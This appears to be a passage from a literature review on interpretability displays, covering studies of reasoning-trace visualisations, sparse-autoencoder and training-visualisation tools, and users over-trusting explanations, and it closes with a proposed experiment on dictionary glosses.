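Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also called a trace, but it consists of tokens, not activations. The written steps affect the answer because the model reads them back as input, but they don't necessarily describe everything that influenced the answer. One question in the PatchLens quiz covers the related mistake of treating a model's explanation of its own reply as a log of what happened inside the model. According to the quiz's correct answer, the explanation is newly generated text.

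In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied displays of written reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on three problems into phases, and to label and summarise each phase. Eighteen people worked through one problem as plain text, one as expandable blocks and one as a timeline. Eleven of them came from computer science and engineering.

| Result | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
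|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of strategy summary, out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in estimating the share spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The displays helped participants navigate long texts, and participants rated the timeline as significantly easier than plain text. Some of the other gains were almost guaranteed, because both displays stated the share of steps spent on checking and included summaries that would help anyone who had to write one. Nearly everyone could tell from plain text whether the final answer was correct, which left little room for improvement.

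Felder and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written reasoning matches the model's underlying processes, but they also credit the displays with a "better assessment of the model's inner working". Their results support the narrower claim that the displays helped people follow what the model wrote.

### Who takes part

Several other evaluations also used computer science students. Li and colleagues built ConceptViz to help users find and test sparse autoencoder features that match a concept they type in, such as "negative emotions". They recruited 12 computer science students who had taken part in language-model research and had some knowledge of sparse autoencoders. These participants were a reasonable choice for a research tool, though the researchers concede that the study may have missed problems novices would face. The average ratings were all above 4 out of 5. Even with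 their background, one of the 12 asked for a diagram of the transformer to connect the interface to the concepts behind it.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) present *NeuroViz* as a response to newcomers' difficulty in interpreting neural network training. Its 31 evaluators were graduate students in computer science and data science who had already studied neural networks. They spent five to seven minutes with each of seven tools, including Transformer Explainer, and then rated them. NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 80.97, and more than 70% of participants said the visualisations made network training seem substantially more transparent. The study did not test whether participants understood training better, and experienced students' ratings are weak evidence of how beginners would fare.

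### Reading too much into an explanation

A display can also do harm if people draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a prediction. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Schuff and colleagues in which people took highlighted words to be causes of the prediction even when the model did not rely on them. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even people who work with machine learning trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and used it for purposes the methods could not support.

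The same risk seems likely with a grid of words, since a cell marked "France" looks more like a statement than a coloured patch does. The PatchLens evaluation did not test this directly. PatchLens users' high self-ratings were about language models in general, and the workshop students were cautious about their findings.

The ReTrace study may be an example. Participants gave the reasoning a median rating of 5 out of 5 for logical soundness when it was shown as blocks, and 4 when it was shown as plain text. Felder and colleagues count the higher rating as slightly better, but the blocks did not make the reasoning sounder. They may have helped people notice good logic that was already there, or the tidy layout may have made the logic look better than it was. One participant said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result", but written reasoning cannot guarantee that understanding.

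Teaching people about the mechanism doesn't reliably improve their judgement either. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, who gave people a short explanation of how a language model works and where it fails. It did not make them less likely to follow ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. But a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues found that students judged a model's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop.

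### Traces with dictionary entries

None of these studies adds dictionary glosses or ontology links to a display of activations and tests the result on non-experts. PatchLens's glossary explains the interface's own terms, not the words in the cells. Trepan Reloaded used an ontology, but its decision trees don't display a network's activations.

Glosses might help a reader who sees "bank" in a cell and doesn't know which meaning applies. But as with "phot", a program could also attach a wrong entry, with no sign of uncertainty, to a fragment such as the "co" in the workshop student's prompt about pilots.

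A useful experiment would randomly assign non-experts to the same grid with or without glosses and ask them to interpret new prompts. Some of the glosses should be wrong, to measure how often people notice. The questions should also separate what a word means from whether the model uses it, because even a correct gloss only gives the word's meaning.
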